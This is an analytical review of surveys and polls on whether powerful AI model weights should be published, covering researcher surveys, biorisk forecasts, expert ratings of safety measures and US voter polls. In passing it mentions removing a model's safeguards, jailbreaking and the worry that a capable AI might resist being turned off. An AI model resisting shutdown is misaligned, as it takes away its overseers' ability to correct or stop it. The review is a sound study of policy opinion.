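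A petition also records only agreement. If GovAI had circulated its open-sourcing statement as a letter, it might have collected 43 signatures, and the seven people who disagreed would have been indistinguishable from the 41 who didn't reply to the invitation.

The other letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is dated 24 July. It concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but asks policymakers not to restrict them prematurely. No individual employees signed it. The 25 original signatories were all companies and other organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face, and Willison counted 235 signatories by early August.

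A company's signature on the letter is a poor guide even to the company's own practice. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* pointed out that Google and OpenAI signed within days, although both sell mostly closed models. It also suggested that how a company makes money helps predict its position, since a chip maker gains from every additional model, whereas a lab that sells access to its own model does not. Anthropic did not sign and instead published a statement by Amodei, who wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. This company position on pre-release review doesn't show how many of Anthropic's staff would publish the weights of a model that passed.

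A company and its senior staff can diverge widely in public, as they did at Meta. Meta was an original signatory of the open-weights letter. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, then signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* noted that on the same day Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, criticised rival labs for talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Zhao may still support open weights as firmly as Zuckerberg does, since neither letter records his view on them.

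## What surveys of AI researchers at large asked about openness

In summer 2024, social scientists at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers whether advanced AI models should be open source, and most of those who answered agreed. In the GovAI survey, 84% of experts wanted labs to show that open-sourcing a powerful model was safe before doing it. A person can hold both views, so the two results may conflict less than they appear to. The other large surveys of AI researchers seem not to have covered openness, so most of the evidence about the wider field comes from the UCL question.

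### An earlier question about publishing research

In 2019, when OpenAI was publishing GPT-2 in stages, AI researchers were already arguing about what to release. That autumn, 524 people who had published at leading machine learning conferences answered a survey on the ethics and governance of their field. A strong majority thought that research institutions should review work for possible harms before publishing it.

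Almost all of GovAI's experts later agreed with a similar statement, so the specialists and the wider field seem to have had the same opinion of review. The 2019 answers are dated, since they come from the time of GPT-2, which could do little more than write passable paragraphs. They also don't show how many of these researchers wanted open weights, because a reviewer could approve a paper and still hold back the trained model.

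### The UCL question

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) is based on answers from 4,260 researchers in more than 90 countries, about one in 13 of those the UCL team invited. More than three quarters worked in universities. The team believes it is the largest survey of AI researchers to date.

Respondents rated their agreement with the statement "Advanced AI models should be open-source". The statement doesn't specify which models count as advanced, or whether companies should open them voluntarily or governments should require them to. Read literally, it covers every advanced model, including any that its developer has found to be dangerous. Some of those who agreed probably had a general principle in mind and would have made exceptions if asked about them.

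The team deliberately left "open source" undefined because people in AI dispute its meaning, and they warn that the answers depend on how each respondent understood it. This matters more for researchers than it would for voters, because many researchers know that the strict definition includes training data. Only a quarter of respondents thought AI companies should be free to train on any publicly available text or images, and more than 65% wanted companies to get permission or offer an opt-out. Some who favoured open-source models may therefore have wanted companies to disclose their training data, which an open-weight release doesn't require.

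The UCL team gave the result little attention. The first report on the survey, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), came with a list of 13 findings, none of them about open source. The 2026 paper covers the result in half a sentence and a caveat about the definition.

### Why researchers might favour open models

A majority of respondents also agreed that the technology industry has too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. O'Donovan and colleagues present this result together with the one on open source but don't report whether the same people agreed with both statements. Many plausibly did, since academics can rarely afford to train a leading model and need the weights to study how one works internally.

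Some of the written answers support this explanation. When asked what worried them most about AI, one respondent wrote that "only the rich and big organizations can afford the GPUs", the chips used for training. Another worried that leading research no longer happens in universities. But only 0.6% of answers were about costs and 0.9% about the state of AI research, while 3.9% mentioned the concentration of power.

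Enthusiasm for fast progress doesn't explain the support for open models well. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reported that 29% of respondents wanted AI developed as quickly as possible and about 40% did not. If more than half favoured open models, then at least a fifth of all respondents must have favoured them without wanting the fastest possible development.

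### Open models and the fear of misuse

These researchers worried most about misuse, which is also the main argument against open weights. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes how the UCL team sorted 3,718 written answers by hand. The two most common topics were malicious use (10.6%) and misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%). In a separate question that let people choose several concerns, 59% chose increased cybercrime.

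If 59% of respondents worried about cybercrime and more than 50% wanted advanced models to be open source, at least 9% held both views, and the actual share is probably much larger.

These views are compatible. A researcher may think that criminals can get what they need from closed models anyway, or that openness is worth some additional crime. A researcher's view also depends on the kind of misuse they have in mind, and Karanam notes that few respondents described specific cases. Existing models can already write fake news, so someone worried about that may see little to gain from keeping a new model's weights private. A researcher worried about biological weapons has a much stronger reason to care about the next release.

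Two thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects. It isn't obvious how this would apply to open models. If a company publishes a model, a stranger removes its safeguards and a third person uses the altered copy to commit fraud, both the company and the stranger could be considered the copy's creators. A researcher who supports openness and holds the original developer responsible would be asking companies to publish their models and accept liability for what strangers do with them. The survey didn't cover whether supporters of openness would accept that.

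### What "advanced" meant in 2024

Tech Brew pointed out that the UCL survey predates reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The result is therefore best read as support for opening the leading models of 2024. Opinion could have moved either way since then. Stronger models give people more reason to fear misuse, but researchers have had two more years to build their work on open models and may be more reluctant to give them up.

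### Surveys that asked about something else

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) mainly collected forecasts from 2,778 conference authors. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people for a 2025 report. Neither survey appears to have included a question about whether models should be open.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about how AI would affect the global order by 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that 46% expected that only a few actors would be able to develop frontier AI, while 54% expected that dozens of states and other actors would.

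The 54% were predicting who would be able to build frontier systems, which takes far more than downloading one, so their answer doesn't show that they support open models. Brandt and Segal suspect that the experts split because some expect frontier models to remain expensive and others expect new methods or chips to make them cheap. An expert in the second group might think that withholding weights has little lasting effect, because others will soon be able to train similar models.

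*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites an online poll that did concern openness, though in an extreme case. In the poll, run by YouCongress, AI experts were split on banning future open-source models "that can be used to create weapons of mass destruction". This split can be consistent with GovAI's 84%, because a ban is a much stronger measure than a norm for labs, and some people who think a lab should withhold a dangerous model would not want the government to outlaw it. The poll deserves little weight without a clear account of who these experts were and how the organisers found them.

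### How safety specialists differ from other researchers

GovAI chose people for their record in AGI safety and governance, whereas UCL surveyed AI researchers of every kind, from theorists to people who apply existing systems, many of whose work has little to do with the scenarios that safety specialists study. In the UCL survey, 24% of respondents disagreed that AGI is inevitable, and only 3.4% of the written answers named existential risk as the main worry.

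The 3.4% figure makes the wider field look less concerned than it is. UCL asked for a single top worry, so a researcher who feared both mass unemployment and human extinction had to choose. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That figure may be too high, since people who care about safety were probably more likely to answer a survey about it. But most of the gap between 3.4% and 77% surely comes from the questions, because far more people will agree that a risk deserves concern than will name it as their greatest fear.

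In Field's survey, safety researchers and other experts rated the same nine statements. Several concerned beliefs that could affect someone's view of openness, though none was about openness itself. The averages below are on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), with 3 as neutral.

| Statement (shortened) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
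| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers differed from the other two groups on nearly every statement, while academics and people in industry gave similar answers. The exception was the last statement, that safety work is a waste of time, which all three groups tended to reject. Academics and people in industry therefore don't seem hostile to safety, but they are less convinced than safety researchers that there is a catastrophe to prevent.

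The statement about turning AIs off is the most relevant to open weights, because nobody can shut down every downloaded copy of a model. Someone who relies on being able to turn an AI off for safety therefore ought to be wary of open release. But respondents probably weren't thinking about downloads, because the usual worry behind this statement is that a capable AI might resist being turned off.

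The group of safety researchers was tiny. Their averages fit a group of exactly seven people (1.57 is 11/7, and 1.29 is 9/7), and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which Field also belonged to. The academics' averages fit a group of 55. Even so, the gap on turning AIs off is too large to put down to chance alone. Answers to that statement had a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they spread) of 1.32 across the whole sample. If both groups' answers were about that spread out, the margin of error for the gap would be

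1.96 × 1.32 × √(1/7 + 1/55) = 1.04

and the gap itself is 2.93 − 1.29 = 1.64. What the calculation can't show is whether safety researchers from other programmes would have answered like these seven.

Field found that the least worried experts also knew the least about safety research. Thirty percent of the academics had either never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard of it. Field concludes that people communicating about AI safety should start by explaining the basic concepts.

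Reading more about the risks might lead researchers at large to share GovAI's caution about open-sourcing, but the correlation is weak evidence for this. People who already fear a catastrophe are more likely to study the risks than people who find the idea implausible.

Whether people worry about AI or want it developed quickly may not predict their views on openness. Field describes two outlooks, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent, and found that people with the first outlook tended to want AGI sooner. They might also want open models, but the UCL results don't fit such a simple division. Respondents who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), and also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

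### Do the two groups disagree about openness?

UCL's statement is about whether models should be open, while GovAI's is about what a lab must show before it opens one. A researcher could hold any of four positions:

| | Agrees that labs must show safety first | Disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agrees that advanced models should be open source** | Labs should aim to publish their models, after showing that each is safe | Labs should publish unless someone else shows a danger |
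| **Disagrees** | Labs should keep most advanced models closed, because few could pass the test | Labs should be free to decide for themselves |

If most researchers are in the top left cell, general researchers and specialists could largely agree despite the two headline results. Neither survey shows how many people are in each cell, and no published survey seems to have put both statements to the same group.

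Specialists and other researchers probably differ somewhat in their views about releasing weights. The main reason to demand proof of safety is the fear that a release could do severe, irreversible damage, and Field's results suggest that specialists take catastrophic risks much more seriously than other researchers do.

The difference between the groups seems to depend more on researchers' speciality than on their employer. Academics have more to gain from open models than lab staff do, yet academics in GovAI's survey had the highest average agreement with its open-sourcing statement of any sector, though there were only 11 of them.

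## Expert estimates of what restricting model weights would achieve

Some surveys ask experts what a measure would do, without asking whether anyone should adopt it. An expert's forecast can be evidence for a measure that the expert opposes. For example, a biologist might think that a ban on publishing powerful models' weights would lower the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic from 1% to 0.8%, but still oppose the ban because her hospital runs an open model on patient records that it can't send to an outside company.

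Two studies have collected expert estimates of what measures affecting open weights would achieve. In one, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, asked experts how much a set of safeguards would reduce the risk of an epidemic. In the other, 76 experts rated 27 ways of reducing risks from AI. Neither study measured the effect of restricting weights on its own.

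### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME, the Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments). They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also made conditional forecasts, in which they supposed that something about AI was true and estimated the risk in that case. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts:

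| What the experts supposed | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make living influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

Short accounts of the study, including its abstract, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, tend to mention the rise to 1.5% and then the fall to 0.4%. But the experts judged the safeguards in the influenza scenario, where the risk started at 1.25%. The sums are:

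risk that AI adds = 1.25 − 0.3 = 0.95 percentage points

risk that the safeguards remove = 1.25 − 0.4 = 0.85 percentage points

0.85 / 0.95 = 0.89

The median forecasts therefore imply that the safeguards would cancel about nine tenths of the added risk.

### How much of the reduction comes from closed weights?

The safeguards came in two packages. In the AI package, a rule kept the weights of frontier models closed, and the models had protections against jailbreaking (tricking a model into answering requests it should refuse). In the DNA package, major economies required companies that make synthetic DNA and similar molecules to screen their customers and orders. The 0.4% forecast assumes that both packages are in place.

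The experts' assessment therefore included closed weights. This is easy to miss because the Forecasting Research Institute left them out of its list of key findings, where it attributes the fall to jailbreak protections and screening. The abstract mentions only "LLM safeguards" (LLMs are large language models, the kind behind chatbots).

The experts judged closed weights and jailbreak protections only as a pair, so their forecasts don't show how much of the reduction comes from closed weights. If no safeguard makes an epidemic more likely, closed weights alone would lower the median by between 0 and 0.85 points. The Institute also charted the forecasts for each package separately, which helps to compare AI safeguards with DNA screening but doesn't isolate the effect of closed weights.

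Even a better survey would have trouble separating the effect of closed weights from that of jailbreak protections, because each depends on the other. Protections do little if anyone can download and retrain the model, and closed weights do much less if the hosted model will answer a terrorist's questions. If each measure achieved almost nothing alone but the two together achieved a lot, crediting either one with most of the result would be arbitrary.

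DNA screening could still stop someone who gets instructions from a downloaded model, since they may need to buy genetic material. Good screening could therefore reduce the benefit of restricting model weights. But a capable model might help an attacker get around the screening. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) includes this kind of help in a scenario where AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%.

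The effect of a restriction also depends on its timing. If the model that enabled half of non-experts to make influenza were already available for download, restricting later models would not stop people from using it. The experts presumably imagined that the restriction came first, but the Institute doesn't specify this in its summary.

A fall of 0.85 percentage points in the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people would save at least 850 lives a year on average (0.0085 × 100,000). That is a strong argument for the two packages together. The strength of the argument for closed weights alone depends on their share of that fall, for which there is no figure, and on what hospitals, researchers and small companies would lose. The published findings don't include the experts' views on whether governments should impose the rule.

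The Institute told TIME in 2025 that it planned to survey the same experts again. It could then ask them for two forecasts that both assume good jailbreak protections on hosted models, one with companies allowed to publish weights and one with publication banned. The difference would be the first direct estimate of what restricting weights adds to those protections.

### How reliable are these forecasts?

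The experts underestimated how fast AI would progress. Most thought AI would not match the top virology team until after 2030. By April 2025, two months after the survey ended, the Institute and SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, had found that OpenAI's o3 model already did.

Experts' conditional forecasts implied that this result would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.3% towards 1.5%, but a later survey suggests that it didn't. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that the Institute questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists some months after the o3 result. Their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, although this survey used a slightly broader definition that also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion of damage. The respondents were not necessarily the same people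 as before, and some may not have heard about o3. Still, the unchanged median is a reason to doubt that experts would cut their estimates to 0.4% if governments adopted the safeguards.

In the later survey, forecasters also predicted the results of an experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use language models. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

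The experimenters had the biosecurity safeguards removed from some of the relevant models, so participants using those models had roughly what someone could get by downloading an open model and stripping out its refusals. In mid-2025, that seems to have given novices little practical help, which would mean that closing weights could have done little to reduce this particular risk at the time. But the trial was small enough that it could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. Its percentages fit five successes among 76 people and four among 77. Models have also become far more capable since mid-2025.

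Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group and only 5% of the other group succeeded, the median rose to 0.7%.

However, the experts disagreed widely about the baseline risk. In the first round, a quarter of them put it at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. For those with the lowest estimates, even a perfect safeguard could remove almost no risk. The median reduction of 0.85 points in the earlier study may therefore describe few individual experts' views well.

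### Ratings of 27 safety measures

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* covers more kinds of harm but contains no probability estimates. In August 2024, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute and his colleagues surveyed 76 of the 303 experts they approached. The experts specialised in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

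Respondents rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, weapons and other serious threats to public health, and discrimination. They were asked to assume that the law required the measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it. These assumptions set aside some of the hardest practical questions about open weights, such as whether a country's rule could affect models published abroad.

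None of the 27 measures was simply a limit on open weights. The researchers had started with more than 100 candidates, including GovAI's statement on open-sourcing. In June 2024, 15 people attending an AI safety conference rated a shortlist of 37. One item was that developers should release weights only if a sufficient period of API access had revealed no substantial harm. It ranked in neither the top five nor the bottom five.

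By the final survey, this item had shrunk to one sentence in the description of "deploying powerful models in stages". Under this measure, developers would start with few users and applications, then widen API access as monitoring increased their confidence. They would have to do this before open-sourcing a model. Each expert rated the description as a whole, so the results don't show what they thought of the condition on open-sourcing.

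Staged deployment was not among the researchers' eight priority measures, which they chose by how effective experts thought each measure was and how often experts included it in their ten preferred measures. Reporting safety incidents did best, with 70% to 91% of experts agreeing that it would reduce risk, depending on the kind of risk. The figures were 70% to 86% for assessing risks before deployment and 62% to 87% for third-party audits.

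The researchers counted at least 91% of experts as thinking each measure feasible, including staged deployment. "Feasible" meant only that the science and technology were mature enough, and the researchers appear to have counted everyone who didn't tick "not feasible". An expert who thought a measure politically hopeless or prohibitively expensive had no reason to tick that box.

The written comments are more informative about open weights. Several experts thought staged deployment would not apply to open-source models, or would achieve less if the developer eventually published the weights. Others pointed out that criminals could wait for the full release. Some of these experts seem to have either overlooked the sentence requiring staged access before open-sourcing or thought it didn't help much.

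Open models also came up as a weakness of other measures:

- Developers may be unable to restrict fine-tuning of an open-source model.
- Checks on customers are hard to apply to models that people run on their own machines.
- Bans on high-stakes uses are hard to enforce for open-weight models.
- If a developer makes a model "unlearn" a dangerous skill, users of an open model may be able to restore it.

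Filtering a model's inputs and outputs was one of the eight priority measures, with 51% to 84% agreement, but it has the same weakness. Some of the benefit that experts expected from such measures therefore depends on companies keeping control of their models. This is indirect evidence that closed weights would reduce risk, but it doesn't indicate by how much.

The researchers also asked what else a regulator could usefully require. Two suggestions were a ban on open access to models above a certain risk or capability threshold, and a rule against irreversibly releasing weights before an evaluation. The rule would let a company publish any model that did well in the evaluation, while the ban could keep the most capable models closed indefinitely. The published list doesn't show how many people made each suggestion.

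### Two surveys with no published results on open weights

In a 2023 survey, the think tank Rethink Priorities asked which intermediate goals in AI governance would help the long-run development of AI go well. According to its *Publications* page, it contacted 229 people it believed to be knowledgeable about the subject. It shares a summary of the results on request, with rules about passing them on, but no finding on open weights appears to be public.

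The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a panel that makes regular predictions about AI (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Its advertised topics include work, medicine and energy, but not open weights. The fourth round came closest to the subject, with questions about AI research, company valuations and data centres (Forecasting Research Institute, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*).

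### Where judgements of effect and of norms differ

Third-party audits and risk assessments before deployment were near the top of GovAI's list of things labs should do. Both were also among the eight priority measures in the 2024 survey, which asked experts about the measures' effects. The two surveys are not fully independent, because the later survey's list of candidate measures included all 50 of GovAI's statements.

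Support for a norm was often higher than confidence in its effect. In GovAI's survey, 98% agreed that labs should commission audits, but for at least one kind of risk in the 2024 survey, only 62% agreed that audits would work, even if companies carried them out well. The gap is clearer for checks on customers, which most of GovAI's experts wanted labs to make. In the 2024 survey, these checks scored fairly low on effectiveness, and more people called them infeasible (9%) than any other measure. The two surveys had different panels, but it makes sense that people would endorse a cheap precaution even if they expect it to achieve little.

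Uuk and colleagues warn that experts' high rating of a measure's effectiveness "does not necessarily indicate their support for its adoption". One expert they surveyed, commenting on measures to prevent the theft of weights, strongly opposed forcing open-source models to close. A survey about effects can easily miss such objections, because they appear only if a respondent volunteers them.

The evidence on what labs should do about open weights is much more direct than the evidence on what restricting them would achieve. In GovAI's survey, 84% agreed that labs should prove a powerful model is safe before open-sourcing it. The studies of effects support part of the reasoning behind that answer, since experts thought that open models would undermine several other safeguards. But the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% also includes the benefits of jailbreak protections and DNA screening, so it does not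 measure the benefit of closed weights alone.

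## Public polls that asked about open-sourcing powerful AI

American voters have been less keen on open-sourcing powerful AI models than the AI researchers in the UCL survey were. In September 2023, 47% of voters opposed it and 23% supported it. In a later poll, almost certainly from May 2024, 56% opposed it and 15% supported it. AIPI, a think tank that campaigns for a cautious approach to AI, paid for both polls. Organisations that favour openness have also published surveys, but they asked different questions of very different people.

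### The September 2023 poll

YouGov polled 1,118 voters for AIPI from 2 to 6 September 2023, less than two months after Meta released Llama 2. It found that 47% opposed open-sourcing powerful models, 23% supported it and 30% took neither side. AIPI announced that voters were opposed "by 2:1 margin", which is the correct ratio, but opponents were not a majority, and supporters would have outnumbered them if everyone who took neither side had been in favour.

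AIPI didn't quote the question in its press release, but acknowledged that leaving out the unfamiliar term "weights" came "at a slight cost of technical precision".

The release also reports that 71% of voters thought AI's potential risks outweighed its benefits, while 29% worried more about excessive caution. These figures add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had to pick a side. Among voters who took a side on open-sourcing, a similar share, 67% (47 / 70), opposed it, so these results don't show that voters were much surer about AI's risks than about open-sourcing.

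In this poll, 68% of voters thought that companies advocating strict controls were trying to do what was best for the public, and 31% thought they were acting out of self-interest. This result bears on the argument that closed models concentrate power, because some supporters of open models suspect that companies call for strict safety rules to protect their own business.

### The full question, with arguments on both sides

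AIPI published the full question from a later poll in its toplines (the questions and total percentages). The toplines are dated 3 May without a year, but 2024 is by far the most likely, because AIPI had run only two polls by September 2023 and weighted this one to the 2020 election. The sample was 1,053 people from web panels.

Respondents first read that open source models are ones whose code is public, "so anyone can use and alter them". They then read an argument from each side. Supporters say that public access spreads the power and benefits of AI among the masses instead of leaving them with a few entities. Opponents say that the models are becoming dangerous and must be controlled, because bad actors could use them to build biological weapons or spread propaganda. Respondents finally answered the question "Should we open source powerful AI models?"

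| Answer | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 15% | 25% | 15% | 5% |
| No | 56% | 48% | 48% | 74% |
| Don't know | 29% | 27% | 37% | 21% |

Because the question doesn't specify who "we" are, someone who answered no might have wanted a law against publishing powerful models, or might only have thought that companies would be wise not to publish them. The question also has no exception for models that have proved safe, unlike the statement GovAI gave experts, so the 56% and GovAI's 84% don't measure the same opinion.

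The UCL statement that advanced models should be open source is a closer match to this poll's question, since neither includes an exception and researchers answered it only a few months later. More than half of the researchers agreed, compared with 15% of the public in this poll. The difference is very large, but the poll's respondents had just read about biological weapons and the researchers hadn't.

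Opposition was nine points higher than in September 2023 and support eight points lower. The two polls had margins of error of 3.2 and 4.9 points, which combine to

√(3.2² + 4.9²) = 5.9

so chance alone probably doesn't explain the change. It may not reflect a change of mind, however, because the later poll used a different sample and may have worded the question differently. The share without an opinion hardly moved (30% and then 29%), even though respondents in the later poll had a definition and two arguments to help them decide.

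### Did Republicans really oppose it more?

Republicans were 26 points more likely than Democrats to answer no. A margin of 4.9 points is what a simple random sample of 400 people would have, so the weighting cost this poll a good deal of precision. If Democrats and Republicans each made up a third of those 400, or about 133 people, the margin for the gap between them would be

1.96 × √(0.74 × 0.26 / 133 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 133) = 0.11

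or 11 points. The gap is well outside that.

But this partisan gap may not have lasted. Republicans in this poll were more worried about AI in general, with 73% somewhat or mostly concerned, compared with 53% of Democrats. In AIPI's January 2025 poll, the figures were 53% and 48%. By June 2026, they were 52% and 61% in AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), so Democrats had become more worried than Republicans. If Republicans opposed open-sourcing in 2024 mainly because they were worried about AI, the parties could now be much closer on the issue, or Democrats could be more opposed.

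AIPI broke down the May answers only by party, so they don't show whether younger people or people who know more about AI view open models more favourably.

### Two polls from the summer of 2024

TIME reported on an AIPI poll of 1,040 Americans from late June 2024 and wrote that voters "may be broadly skeptical" of open-source AI, but gave no figure for this. The nearest result in the article is that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful approach to moving as fast as possible. The careful approach would prevent the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the US, so a person could choose it and still accept companies publishing models without such uses.

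The following month, AIPI polled nearly 1,000 people about the AI views of Donald Trump and his allies. One was the belief of JD Vance, then the Republican vice-presidential candidate, that open-source models could remedy political bias in AI. *What voters want on AI from Trump* (Robertson, 2024), a Politico newsletter, reported that only 31% agreed with Vance. That figure appears to cover only Trump voters, not everyone polled, because the newsletter's preceding sentence is about them.

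This is a low number for a party's own candidate, especially since many voters thought AI was biased. In September 2023, almost three times as many voters had seen a liberal bias in AI models as had seen a conservative one. Apparently few of them thought open-sourcing would fix the bias, or perhaps few had heard the argument.

A second question offered a choice between more secure models, which would protect against Chinese competition, and less secure ones that might protect free speech. Respondents preferred the secure models by 43 points. Robertson took this to suggest that few people share the free-speech case for open-source AI. He may be right, but someone who cares about both free speech and competition from China could easily have put China first. The question also presented the models that are better for free speech as less secure, which is disputed.

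### The question about exports

AIPI has asked several times about keeping American AI from potential adversaries. In May 2024 and January 2025, it asked, in identical wording, whether exporting powerful AI models to countries such as China should be illegal. Open source appeared only at the end of the question's case against a ban, in detractors' claim that export controls would be hard to enforce without threatening open-source models and raising the cost of AI.

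| | May 2024 | June 2024 | January 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For restrictions | 64% | 63% | 63% | 64% |
| Against | 13% | 14% | 15% | 16% |
| Democrats for | 60% | 59% | 62% | 61% |
| Republicans for | 76% | 73% | 66% | 72% |

The broader June 2026 question covered AI software and hardware, named Russia as well as China, and no longer mentioned open source.

These figures don't clearly show that the public opposes open weights. An export ban without an exception for open models would in practice stop companies from publishing the models it covers, because people in China can download a model once it is published. But many respondents won't have worked this out from half a sentence about enforcement, and some presumably pictured a company selling its technology to a foreign government.

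The same people answered both questions in the May 2024 poll. Since 64% backed the export ban and only 15% wanted to open-source powerful models, at least 49% (64 − 15) must have backed the ban without supporting open-sourcing, which is more than three quarters of the ban's supporters. But some of them answered "don't know" on open-sourcing, so not all 64% can be counted as opponents of it.

### The 2026 dispute over Chinese models

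In July 2026, the debate turned to whether the US should ban Chinese open-source models. In *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source*, Feng (2026) described how people in Silicon Valley began arguing about a ban because the Chinese company Moonshot had released a new model. By September, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

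No American pollster appears to have published a question on whether people in the US should be free to download Chinese models. The older results are a poor substitute, because a voter who doesn't want American companies to give powerful models to China may see no harm in an American business running a Chinese one. Another voter may be comfortable with open models in general but distrust anything made in China.

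AIPI's June 2026 poll, conducted a few weeks before the dispute, asked likely voters to choose a priority for AI policy. Keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage was chosen by 71%, and giving developers freedom to innovate and bring benefits to the public by 17%. In January 2025 the split was 52% to 27%, but the first option didn't mention strategic advantage then. Neither answer shows what voters would want Congress to do about a model that China already has.

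Many Americans would also need background to answer a question about Chinese open models. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 31% of 1,690 adults had heard of DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, compared with 90% who had heard of ChatGPT. Awareness of DeepSeek was 39% among people under 30 and between 27% and 30% in the older groups. Two thirds recognised "Meta AI / Llama", but some of them may have known only Meta AI, the assistant in Meta's apps, and not Llama, the downloadable model.

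Pew Research Center (2026) found in late June that 36% of Americans thought China was ahead in developing AI, 12% thought the US was, and a third were unsure. People who believe China is ahead may want access to its best models, or may worry more about relying on them.

The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN did run a poll on the dispute. *CGTN-Umfrage* (2026), a German-language report of the results, gives these among others:

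- 89.6% thought that AI models could develop quickly only through open use, with improvements and feedback from a wider group of users.
- 82.1% thought that limiting open models, or holding back other countries' AI companies, in the name of national security or intellectual property would ultimately harm the whole AI ecosystem.
- 90.1% thought that the supposed threat from Chinese models was really about America's wish to keep absolute control of AI.

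CGTN posted the poll on its English, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian platforms, and 4,717 internet users took part within 24 hours. The poll probably reached people in many countries, but it can't represent public opinion in any of them, because the participants were people who happened to be on a Chinese state broadcaster's platforms and chose to answer. A larger sample would not have fixed this. The second statement also combines two complaints, so someone who objected only to sanctions on foreign companies could not say so separately.

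### How much the sponsor matters

The sponsors of these polls want different things, and they also asked about different things:

| Poll | Sponsor's position | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, September 2023 | For caution and regulation | Open-sourcing powerful models | 23% for, 47% against |
| AIPI, May 2024 | For caution and regulation | The same, with an argument from each side | 15% for, 56% against |
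| *CGTN-Umfrage*, July 2026 | Against US limits on Chinese AI | Whether limiting open models or foreign AI companies does harm | 82.1% said it does |
| Mozilla, 2026 | For open-source AI | Which models developers use | 79% open, 71% closed |

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is open about its purpose in the report's introduction, where its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, compares open AI to Mozilla's fight to stop one company from controlling access to the web. Mozilla worked with the research firm SlashData on the developer survey. The largest published breakdowns had roughly 1,400 respondents, only about a fifth of them in North America.

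The 79% can't be compared with AIPI's 15% as a measure of support. A developer may use an open model because it is cheap and still think that companies should withhold the most powerful ones. The base of the 79% also excludes developers who used neither kind of model, since the shares who used both (50%), only open models (29%) and only closed models (21%) add up to 100%.

Mozilla did publish findings that weaken its case for open models. Open models reached production (use in a finished product or service) 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and 26% of developers named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge. Neither finding concerns the danger a published model might pose to third parties.

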